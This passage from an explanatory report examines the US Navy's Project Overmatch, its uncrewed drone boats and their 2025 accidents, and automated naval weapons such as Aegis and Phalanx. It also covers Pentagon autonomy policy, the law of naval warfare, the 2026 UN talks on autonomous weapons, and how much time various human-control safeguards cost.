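Before the exercise, the New Zealand Defence Force confirmed in *OIA 2026 5755 Project Overmatch* (2026), a reply to a journalist's request, that its staff would run command-and-control experiments there in support of Overmatch. Its part was modest, as it had spent about $154,000 that financial year on travel to development events and had no permanent staff at the project office. It agreed that the network was meant to support long-range fires (attacks on distant targets).

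ExecutiveGov (2026) counted 40 experiments at RIMPAC, including some with uncrewed vessels. But the partners have released no figures on how the shared network performed, such as how many messages arrived late or how often ships from two navies identified the same contact differently.

The second figure matters a great deal when navies work with allies. When Manchester joined the link in 1988, a track number that Vincennes had first used for one aircraft passed to another, although every ship was following the rules. Five navies with different combat systems have more chances to create such confusion. Common data formats would reduce it if all five also mean the same thing by a word like "hostile".

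### Claims about speed

The closest thing to a measured gain comes from the Marine Corps. In March 2026, Marines in Dynamis digitally shared the planned flight paths of their artillery rockets with other units so that aircraft could stay clear. They said this cut the time needed to clear the airspace by "up to 80%". That is a best case reported by the people who ran the trial, and the U.S. Marine Corps account does not give the original time. The saving could therefore be minutes, which would be valuable, or only seconds, which might not change anything.

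The trial was on land, but the method would be useful at sea. A shared flight path could have warned the crew of the helicopter approaching Gettysburg without anyone calling them.

GAO recorded two larger claims. Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting methods from a Pentagon experiment. An Army corps had processed 55 targets a day during one operation, and its officials believed that AI tools could raise this to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. If a person spent ten minutes checking each target, 55 targets would take about nine hours of work a day, and 5,000 would take 833 hours, or more than a hundred people working eight-hour shifts. Without those people, most targets would get a cursory check or none. Neither claim includes how many of the targets were correct.

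Overmatch is the Navy's share of a wider effort to connect all the American services and their allies. The Pentagon requested over $1.4 billion for the wider effort in fiscal 2025. GAO mainly criticized the Pentagon for still having no framework, after more than five years, to guide this spending or measure progress. Officials at several regional and global commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. The effort's original slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely saw this as unrealistic and unhelpful. The services were still building their own systems mostly in isolation, and excessive secrecy kept them from sharing data. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and part of the third.

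The Army's counterpart to Overmatch has since drawn similar criticism, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. This means that Congress is paying for faster decisions without a common way to find out whether it is getting them, though it does not show that Overmatch is failing.

### How many uncrewed vessels there are, and who runs them

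An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat or ship that a person steers from elsewhere or that steers itself. The Navy's most common one is the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot (5-metre) boat made by the Baltimore company BlackSea that can carry up to 1,000 pounds. The Navy does not publish how many it has. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried in Dawn, found that BlackSea was building dozens a month. A boat in a July 2025 video was numbered GARC-096, so if the boats are numbered in order, there were nearly a hundred by then.

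Dedicated naval units run these boats. Operators can control them one by one or as a swarm, and either steer a boat by hand or give it a target to follow by radar, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). In that exercise, held on 17 July 2026 during RIMPAC, a GARC took part in sinking the retired assault ship Peleliu. Earlier that month, American forces sent three of Saronic's rival Corsair boats against a submarine and ship repair facility at Bandar Abbas, the port from which Flight 655 had taken off.

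Both targets were easy to identify, because a repair yard does not move and everyone at the exercise knew what the empty Peleliu was. The two cases show that the boats can reach a target, but they give almost no evidence on whether software can tell an Iranian patrol boat from a fishing boat in a crowded strait.

The Navy's larger uncrewed ships have had a slower start. It planned two types, merged them into one programme in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)*), and then cancelled that programme. In March 2026 it started again with a competition between companies' own designs, for which the requirements include room for two 40-foot containers of sensors or other equipment (Collins, 2026, *All About the Navy’s MUSV*). Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, wrote that the Navy had "persistently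 struggled" in this area.

The September order was for 30 ships from three companies, at an average of $40 million each, with the first due by the end of September 2027. The plan had been to buy 36 in fiscal 2026. A month after the order, Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* that a medium vessel was deploying for the first time.

GAO had attributed earlier delays partly to how the Navy organized the work. According to The Maritime Executive's summary of its findings, uncrewed ships competed with crewed ones for money, nobody was responsible for the technology that all uncrewed systems need, and the Navy finalized its requirements before it had developed that technology. In December 2025 the Navy put nearly 50 uncrewed projects under one office, led by Rebecca Gassler, formerly Overmatch's deputy director (ExecutiveBiz's *5 Key Navy Project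 Overmatch Updates*). The change addresses part of the criticism, but Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach* reported that the Navy had not fully carried out the recommendations more than a year after receiving them.

Such vessels could serve as the forward picket described earlier, giving the Navy the extra warning time without risking a crew, as long as their data gets through. ExecutiveBiz's *5 Navy MUSV Updates GovCons Can't Afford to Miss* (2026) lists scouting and screening among the intended uses of a planned fleet of 47.

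### Two accidents off California

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The uncrewed vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. A preliminary investigation found that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command". According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy would not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

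A few weeks later, during another test, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed in the water beyond. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software controlling them. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. The Navy had already dismissed the admiral who ran the office that buys the boats, after an inspector upheld a complaint against him. The office also came under review.

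These accidents matter here because the boats carried out a wrong order, or failed to react to an obstacle, faster than the people nearby could stop them. They were not targeting mistakes, since neither boat was attacking anything. For the first accident, a switch that physically disconnects the engine during a tow would have been a simpler remedy than improving the software's decisions. It would have blocked the command no matter who sent it, much as the firing key on an Aegis ship blocks a launch.

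Later trials of medium ships dealt with some of these problems. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms* reports that the Navy tested whether each ship could perceive its surroundings, follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and complete a long mission. The Navy has not published the scores.

### When the link is lost

At 22 knots, a GARC travels about 680 metres a minute. If jamming cuts it off from its operator for ten minutes, it can be almost 7 km from its last known position. The Navy's fact file *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025) describes the boats and the units that experiment with them, but not what a boat does when it loses contact.

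The boat can stop, which prevents it from attacking the wrong target, but an enemy with a jammer can then halt a whole swarm and perhaps collect the boats. A stopped boat is also a hazard, as the second accident showed.

A boat that has lost its link can return to its own ships. They would see a small, fast, silent boat heading towards them, as they would in an enemy drone boat attack. They could mistake it for an enemy, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado in 2003. The ships would have more time than the Patriot crew did, since a GARC needs about 15 minutes to cover 10 km, but they would need to know that one of their boats had lost its link.

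The boat can also carry on with its last orders. This is probably the best choice if it is only watching. If it is armed, nobody can cancel the attack if a fishing boat moves into the way or the situation changes, so the approval rules for autonomous weapons become important.

The right choice can also change during a mission. A crew could tell a boat to carry on if it loses the link while scouting, but to stop if it loses the link while a weapon is ready to fire. That rule is simple to write, but operators would still have to remember which rule was active on each boat in a swarm, and the rules might differ between boats.

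### Jamming, false data and shared faults

Several radio paths protect a network only if they fail for different reasons. If each of three paths is out 20 per cent of the time, independently, all three are out together only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if half of each path's outages come from a shared cause, such as a jammer that covers all three or a fault in the routing software, all three are out together about 10 per cent of the time, roughly twelve times as often.

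Better routing also doesn't make a message accurate. An enemy who transmits false satellite-navigation signals may shift the position that a ship calculates for itself, and with it the position of every contact the ship reports. If only one ship were affected, CEC's alignment would expose the error because that ship's readings would disagree with the others'. If the false signal shifted the calculated positions of two neighbouring ships by 2 km in the same direction, their readings would still agree. Their interceptors could still work, since interception depends on the target's position relative to the ships, but an uncrewed boat that they sent to a set of coordinates could end up 2 km from the right place.

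A model can misidentify unfamiliar targets even without enemy deception. If it was trained on data from American harbours, that data may not have included the local boats of the Persian Gulf, and a model that must put every object into a known category will mislabel some of them. It should be able to label an object "unknown" and leave the decision to a person. Frequent use of that label saves less time, however, so designers will be under pressure to make it less common.

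Relying on a common supplier creates another weakness. Officials told GAO they worried that the Pentagon could become dependent on one contractor's AI software, which it was using in its experiments. They were mainly concerned about cost and the difficulty of changing supplier. But if a ship, its headquarters and an ally all use the same program, they are also likely to make the same mistake about an unusual object, so agreement between them would be a weak check.

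### The argument over speed and predictable weapon control

The Navy's leaders think being slow is the greater danger. Admiral Karl Thomas, who commands US Fleet Forces Command, said Overmatch's work would help the fleet "outshoot the adversary" (DVIDS's *New Program Manager takes over Project Overmatch*). The same June 2026 announcement credits Overmatch with delivering capabilities during two recent military operations but doesn't describe what those capabilities did. Hughes's equations show how much firing first can matter, so the leaders' fear is reasonable. It is much less clear that getting an update a year sooner helps a fleet fire first.

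Some engineers want to limit where AI is used. Johan Hägg, who manages Saab's 9LV combat system in Sweden, told Asian Military Review that AI was becoming useful for handling large amounts of data, but that "a deterministic approach is necessary within weapon control and engagements". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so testers can repeat a failure and find the rule that caused it, and an officer can learn what the system will do.

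Predictable rules can still be wrong. Patriot's fixed criteria for an anti-radiation missile matched a returning British jet. Hägg's division is also hard to maintain in practice, because the weapon rule depends on the data it receives. If a learned model labels a boat hostile and a fixed rule engages hostile boats, the shot is only as predictable as the label. To get the full benefit, the rule would have to use data that did not come from the model, such as measured speed and distance.

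European companies are automating as much as American ones. Saab says the fully automatic air-defence part of 9LV can start an engagement in under a second and needs only an operator's permission to fire. That figure, like the times from the Aegis demonstration, excludes the time taken to decide. In Italy, Leonardo has built a bridge like a helicopter cockpit for a new class of patrol ship, where two operators can steer and use the short-range weapons. A spokesperson said this cut the minimum watch from eleven or twelve people to seven. A smaller watch reduces handovers and mishearing, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

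There is less dependable public evidence on China. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power, cited by BGR, China is developing a similar approach called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. The report is an American assessment of China's plans and includes no test of how well the systems work at sea. American leaders nevertheless cite a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan as a main reason for wanting swarms of uncrewed boats quickly, so their judgement of how much risk to accept depends partly on a rival programme that outsiders can check even less than Overmatch.

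## Rules on human judgement in the use of automated naval weapons

The main American rule on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. The Department of Defense's original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

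That text is due for replacement. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to have come out by late November, though the Pentagon may not announce one. In April it approved new targeting doctrine without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained the document, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a passage on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

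A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode does select and strike targets by itself, so the official's statement is true only if the gun's program doesn't count as AI.

### What the directive requires

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

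| Class | Who selects the target | Naval example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator picks the target or a specific group of targets; software may track, rank and guide | Aegis in Auto SM |
| Autonomous | The system, once someone has activated it | An armed boat that chooses which ship to attack |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | Aegis in Auto-Special, Phalanx in automatic |

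According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, people routinely confuse these classes. This matters because a weapon's class determines how much review it gets.

All of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A captain who approves a doctrine statement, tests it against local traffic and switches it on can therefore claim to have met the requirement before any target appears. The vagueness has a purpose, since a single standard would be too strict for a last-ditch gun or too loose for a long-range missile, but it also makes violations hard to prove.

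The testing duties are more specific. Testers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand and must show what state the system is in. Gettysburg's displays, with old IFF replies still on the screen, probably would not have met that last standard. After a software change, testers must also check that the change hasn't weakened the safety features, which will be a lot of work if the fleet gets new software as often as planned under Project Overmatch.

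Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the official in charge of research for the first approval and the official in charge of acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The 2023 edition added a flowchart for these decisions. It also added a working group to support the reviewers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the changes made a vague process usable without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted transparent reviews and few waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not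 bind the CIA.

### The exemption for a ship under attack

Autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them, they engage objects and not people, and they are for local defence of a crewed platform or installation against attacks that are time-critical or numerous enough to saturate the defence. The 2023 edition extended similar treatment to supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vessels. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgement.

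| Weapon and use | Senior review | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic, against a missile | Exempt | Whether anyone can stop a burst in time |
| Missile fired on another ship's data, on an officer's order | Not required | Whether he selected the target or accepted the network's choice |
| The same missile, fired in Auto-Special | Exempt if the defence is local | How far "local" extends |
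| Uncrewed vessel that selects a ship to attack | Required | Little, unless an operator has already picked out a specific group of ships |
| Uncrewed vessel that only defends itself | Exempt | Whether it still has a supervisor after losing its link |

The exemption fits Phalanx best. But the 1980s version fired 3,000 rounds a minute, so a supervisor who took two seconds to react would stop the gun only after 100 rounds. Phalanx probably still qualifies as supervised because its short range limits the damage. A missile is also clearly an object, whereas a speedboat carrying four people is harder to classify.

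For a missile fired on remote data, the directive's test is who selected the target, not whose radar detected it. An officer who orders the shot has formally made the selection. But if a shared rule has labelled the track hostile on six ships and recommended which of them should fire, he has contributed very little judgement. The directive covers weapon systems and armed platforms, so it may not cover the source of the data. An unarmed, uncrewed picket could supply the false track that leads to a launch without counting as part of a weapon.

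CSIS proposes to close this gap by treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. Reviews would then cover the software where many of the errors in this history began. Applied literally, though, this could require senior officials to review nearly every radar and data-link update in the fleet. A rule limited to software that can change a track's identity or recommend a shot would keep most of the benefit.

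The word "local" is hard to apply when one ship defends another. A cruiser in Auto-Special that fires at a missile heading for a carrier 35 km away is defending a crewed ship, but not the one carrying the weapon. Ships in a strike group often defend each other this way, so a strict reading would leave much of the group's defence outside the exemption.

An uncrewed vessel that finds and selects its own targets needs the full review, but one that operators send to attack a fixed repair yard does not, because people selected the target. If a self-defending vessel loses its link, it no longer fits the definition of a supervised weapon because nobody can intervene. The safest reading is that it must stop firing, even though an enemy could then jam the link to prevent it from defending itself.

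### The law of armed conflict at sea

Commanders in a war must follow the law of armed conflict, whatever the Pentagon's policy. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarizes their main duties: to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement of the rules for naval warfare, places the duty of precaution on everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack. They must call off the attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. If they doubt whether a normally protected ship or aircraft is helping the enemy, they must presume that it is not. American ships in the Gulf in 1988 did nearly the opposite by labelling every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy, although this label alone was not an order to fire.

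The manual assumes a person who looks at a target and decides. With a doctrine statement, the captain may have made the main decision hours before the target appears. Suppose that at 08:00 he activates a rule that engages any low, fast track without an IFF reply, after checking that no friendly aircraft will fly low near the ship that day. At 15:00 the carrier changes its plan, and jets will now return low after dark. The rule was a reasonable way to distinguish friend from enemy at 08:00, but by evening it no longer is, even though the software hasn't changed. The precaution the law requires is then mostly to keep checking whether the facts behind the rule still hold, and to change the rule when they don't.

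Proportionality is also hard to judge in advance. Shooting down a missile over open water seldom endangers civilians, but a captain setting a rule near a port can't weigh the danger to a ferry that hasn't yet left the quay. The captain can, however, restrict the rule to places and times where serious civilian harm is unlikely.

The law judges a commander on the information reasonably available to him when he acted, so a mistaken shot is not automatically unlawful. That information includes what the crew knew about its equipment, such as the repeated IFF resets on Gettysburg.

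### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, wants a treaty that would still allow much of what ships now do with automated weapons. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, military radars and warships. These are unlikely to lose their military status before the weapon hits, whereas a bus carrying soldiers can become a civilian object again once they get off.

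Phalanx passes this test when it fires at missiles, as does an autonomous boat that hunts warships. But a fishing boat that carries explosives is a military objective only because of its use, so under the ICRC's proposal a person would have to identify it as one. This limit is sensible because a program can infer little about a fishing boat's purpose from its shape and speed.

The limit restricts what a weapon may be set to attack, but it can't guarantee that the weapon will identify its target correctly. The Patriot system that shot down the Tornado used software meant to detect anti-radiation missiles, which are military by nature, but the software's criteria also matched the jet. The ICRC therefore also wants the draft now being negotiated to keep two other provisions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and the other would require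 autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable.

Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, doubts that machines can recognise when fighters are wounded or surrendering and therefore protected by law (WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, 2026). This hardly matters for a gun that shoots at missiles, but it matters a great deal for an armed boat facing a damaged ship whose crew has stopped fighting.

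### Who answers for a rule written in advance

In an early summary, the chair of the UN talks wrote that the law binds states and individuals, "not machines", and that people must apply it through a responsible chain of command (Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*). When a ship uses a doctrine statement, that chain includes the contractor who wrote the code, the officers who drafted the rule, the captain and the officer at the key. On a CEC network, it may also include someone on another ship.

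Each person may have acted reasonably, since the drafter didn't know about the new flight plan, the captain didn't know about the software fault, and the officer at the key had four seconds. Criminal liability usually depends on what one person intended, knew or recklessly ignored, so if several people's small mistakes combine to kill someone, there may be nobody to convict. Supporters of new rules call this the accountability gap. Opponents answer that existing law already makes states and commanders responsible. The chair of the talks outlined this disagreement to ThePrint in March 2026.

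A state remains responsible for its warships no matter who made the error, and a navy can discipline an officer without a criminal conviction. But if the navy keeps the outcome private, as the US Navy did after the Gettysburg shootdown, outsiders can't tell whether it disciplined anyone. A practical improvement would be to make one named officer responsible for reviewing each active rule at set times and whenever the flight plan or the equipment's condition changes, so that investigators would at least know who should have noticed a problem with it.

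### The UN talks in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols include restrictions on mines and a ban on blinding lasers. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to the states a few days later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report contains agreed elements for a possible instrument, covering the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, the application of existing law, human judgement, testing and accountability. It leaves open whether the instrument would be binding.

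The experts reached agreement partly by dropping disputed text. The chair removed a paragraph on acquiring and transferring autonomous weapons because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and he thought "should" would weaken existing duties (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Under the paragraph's earlier wording, in the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), states were not to make or buy autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully.

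The most important passage for navies may be an understanding that In den Bosch put on record just before the adoption. In the United Nations transcript, he said that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon falls outside the definition if people choose a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, but not if they only define a category and the system picks objects within it.

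A doctrine statement defines a category of targets. On this reading, Aegis in Auto-Special mode and Phalanx in automatic mode are both lethal autonomous weapon systems. Because the test is what a system can do, a Phalanx gun in manual mode may also be one. This doesn't make these systems illegal, but the conditions on human judgement and predictable effects would apply to them.

It is still unsettled how much human judgement is required at the moment of firing. In 2025 the chair asked whether people could exercise it indirectly, before the system selects a target (*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will). Türkiye answered on the last day, declaring that the text allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a human authorized earlier. A doctrine statement fits that description almost exactly. By then delegates were also speaking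 of "control and human judgment", although Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for "human" to apply to both. In the adopted word order, an automatic cut-off might count as control.

Human Rights Watch also wanted to keep a draft assurance that only a human can change a system's targets and mission. An officer editing a doctrine statement would satisfy it, but a model that retrains itself on a ship's recordings might not, since which boats it classifies as hostile could change without a human decision.

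At the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The states agreed only to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the convention requires consensus among its 128 parties, and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed (Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026)). The positions below come from that reporting, WGCU and the United Nations transcripts.

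| Naval power | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Against binding rules; proposed five years to draft voluntary guidelines |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| China | Keep developing rules within the convention, by consensus |
| United Kingdom | Welcomed the experts' report; wants further work within the convention |
| France | Wants a strict timetable for binding rules, but was willing to accept the experts' text |
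| Japan, South Korea, Australia | Broadly content with the experts' text |

Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines, but a treaty without the American and Russian navies would leave out two of the fleets it most needs to cover. Inspectors would also have trouble verifying any rule about operating modes, because an Aegis ship looks the same from outside in manual and in Auto-Special.

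### Five safeguards and what they cost in seconds

Most proposals in Washington and Geneva rely on a few practical safeguards. The table compares them using the earlier time budget for a missile flying at 300 metres per second. The crew has 45 seconds for judgement, and the missile crosses the last nautical mile in 6 seconds. The times for reading an alert are assumptions.

| Safeguard | Seconds it costs during an attack | Works in the last 6 seconds? | Error it can catch |
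|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | 1 to press a button; up to 10 or 30 to decide | Only as a button press | A wrong label that other evidence contradicts |
| Power to veto | None, or the length of a built-in pause | Hardly ever | A mistake that somebody else has recognised |
| Limits on area and duration | None | Yes | A harmless object outside the expected place or period |
| Alert when data degrade | 1 or 2 | Rarely | A missing reply that looks like evidence |
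| Recorded logs | None | Yes, but only for later use | A recurring fault, before it causes another accident |

Approval uses up scarce time when several missiles arrive together. In 45 seconds, an officer can judge four missiles if each takes 10 seconds, but only one if each takes 30. Approval can work, as it did when Patriot officers examined the flight data and spared the second F/A-18. But it adds little when the person approving believes the same false report as everybody else, as happened on Vincennes.

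A veto causes no delay if the engagement goes ahead while the supervisor thinks, but the supervisor then has to act quickly. The first missile from Vincennes flew for 21 seconds, and Gettysburg's two launches were about 40 seconds apart. Both intervals are long enough for an order to abort or cease fire, provided that someone knows of the mistake and can get through on the radio. Designers could also add a five-second pause before each launch. A crew with 45 seconds would have time for this, but the pause would use up too much of the 6 seconds available to a Phalanx gun.

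Limits on area and duration don't slow the response to an attack because the captain sets them beforehand. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the UN experts' 2023 report recommended limiting the types of target, duration and geographical scope of operations by autonomous weapons. Longer durations increase the risk that a harmless aircraft will meet the conditions of the firing rule. If six harmless aircraft an hour pass within reach and one in 2,000 meets those conditions, the chance of at least one match is about 0.3% over one hour and 7% over 24 hours.

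| Time the rule is active | Harmless aircraft that pass | Chance that the rule engages at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 0.05% |
| 12 hours | 72 | 3.5% |
| 30 days | 4,320 | 88% |

A captain who switches the rule on only during a raid avoids nearly all of this risk, but has no automatic protection against a surprise attack like the one on Stark. Limits on where the gun can fire involve the same trade-off. Blocking the gun from firing towards a friendly battleship would have prevented Jarrett's accident, but a 30-degree blocked sector leaves the gun unable to cover a twelfth of the horizon. Neither kind of limit protects a friendly jet that flies inside the permitted area at the permitted time.

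An alert about degraded data, such as the IFF warning suggested for Gettysburg, takes a second or two to read. But it covers only faults that the ship's own equipment can detect. It would not have helped the Patriot crew in the Tornado case, because the broken transponder was on the jet.

Logs can help prevent later mistakes, but only if the system saves the right data. Gaps in the Vincennes recordings are one reason why nobody can fully explain the reported descent. To make logs more useful, a ship could also run its doctrine statements against ordinary traffic all year, without firing, and record every airliner or friendly jet that the rules would have engaged. The Navy already does something similar when a ship arrives in a new region. In the example above, continuous testing on a single ship would reveal a rule that picks out one harmless aircraft in 2,000 after about two weeks. If a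 fleet of 80 ships pooled their results, the same rule would show up within hours.
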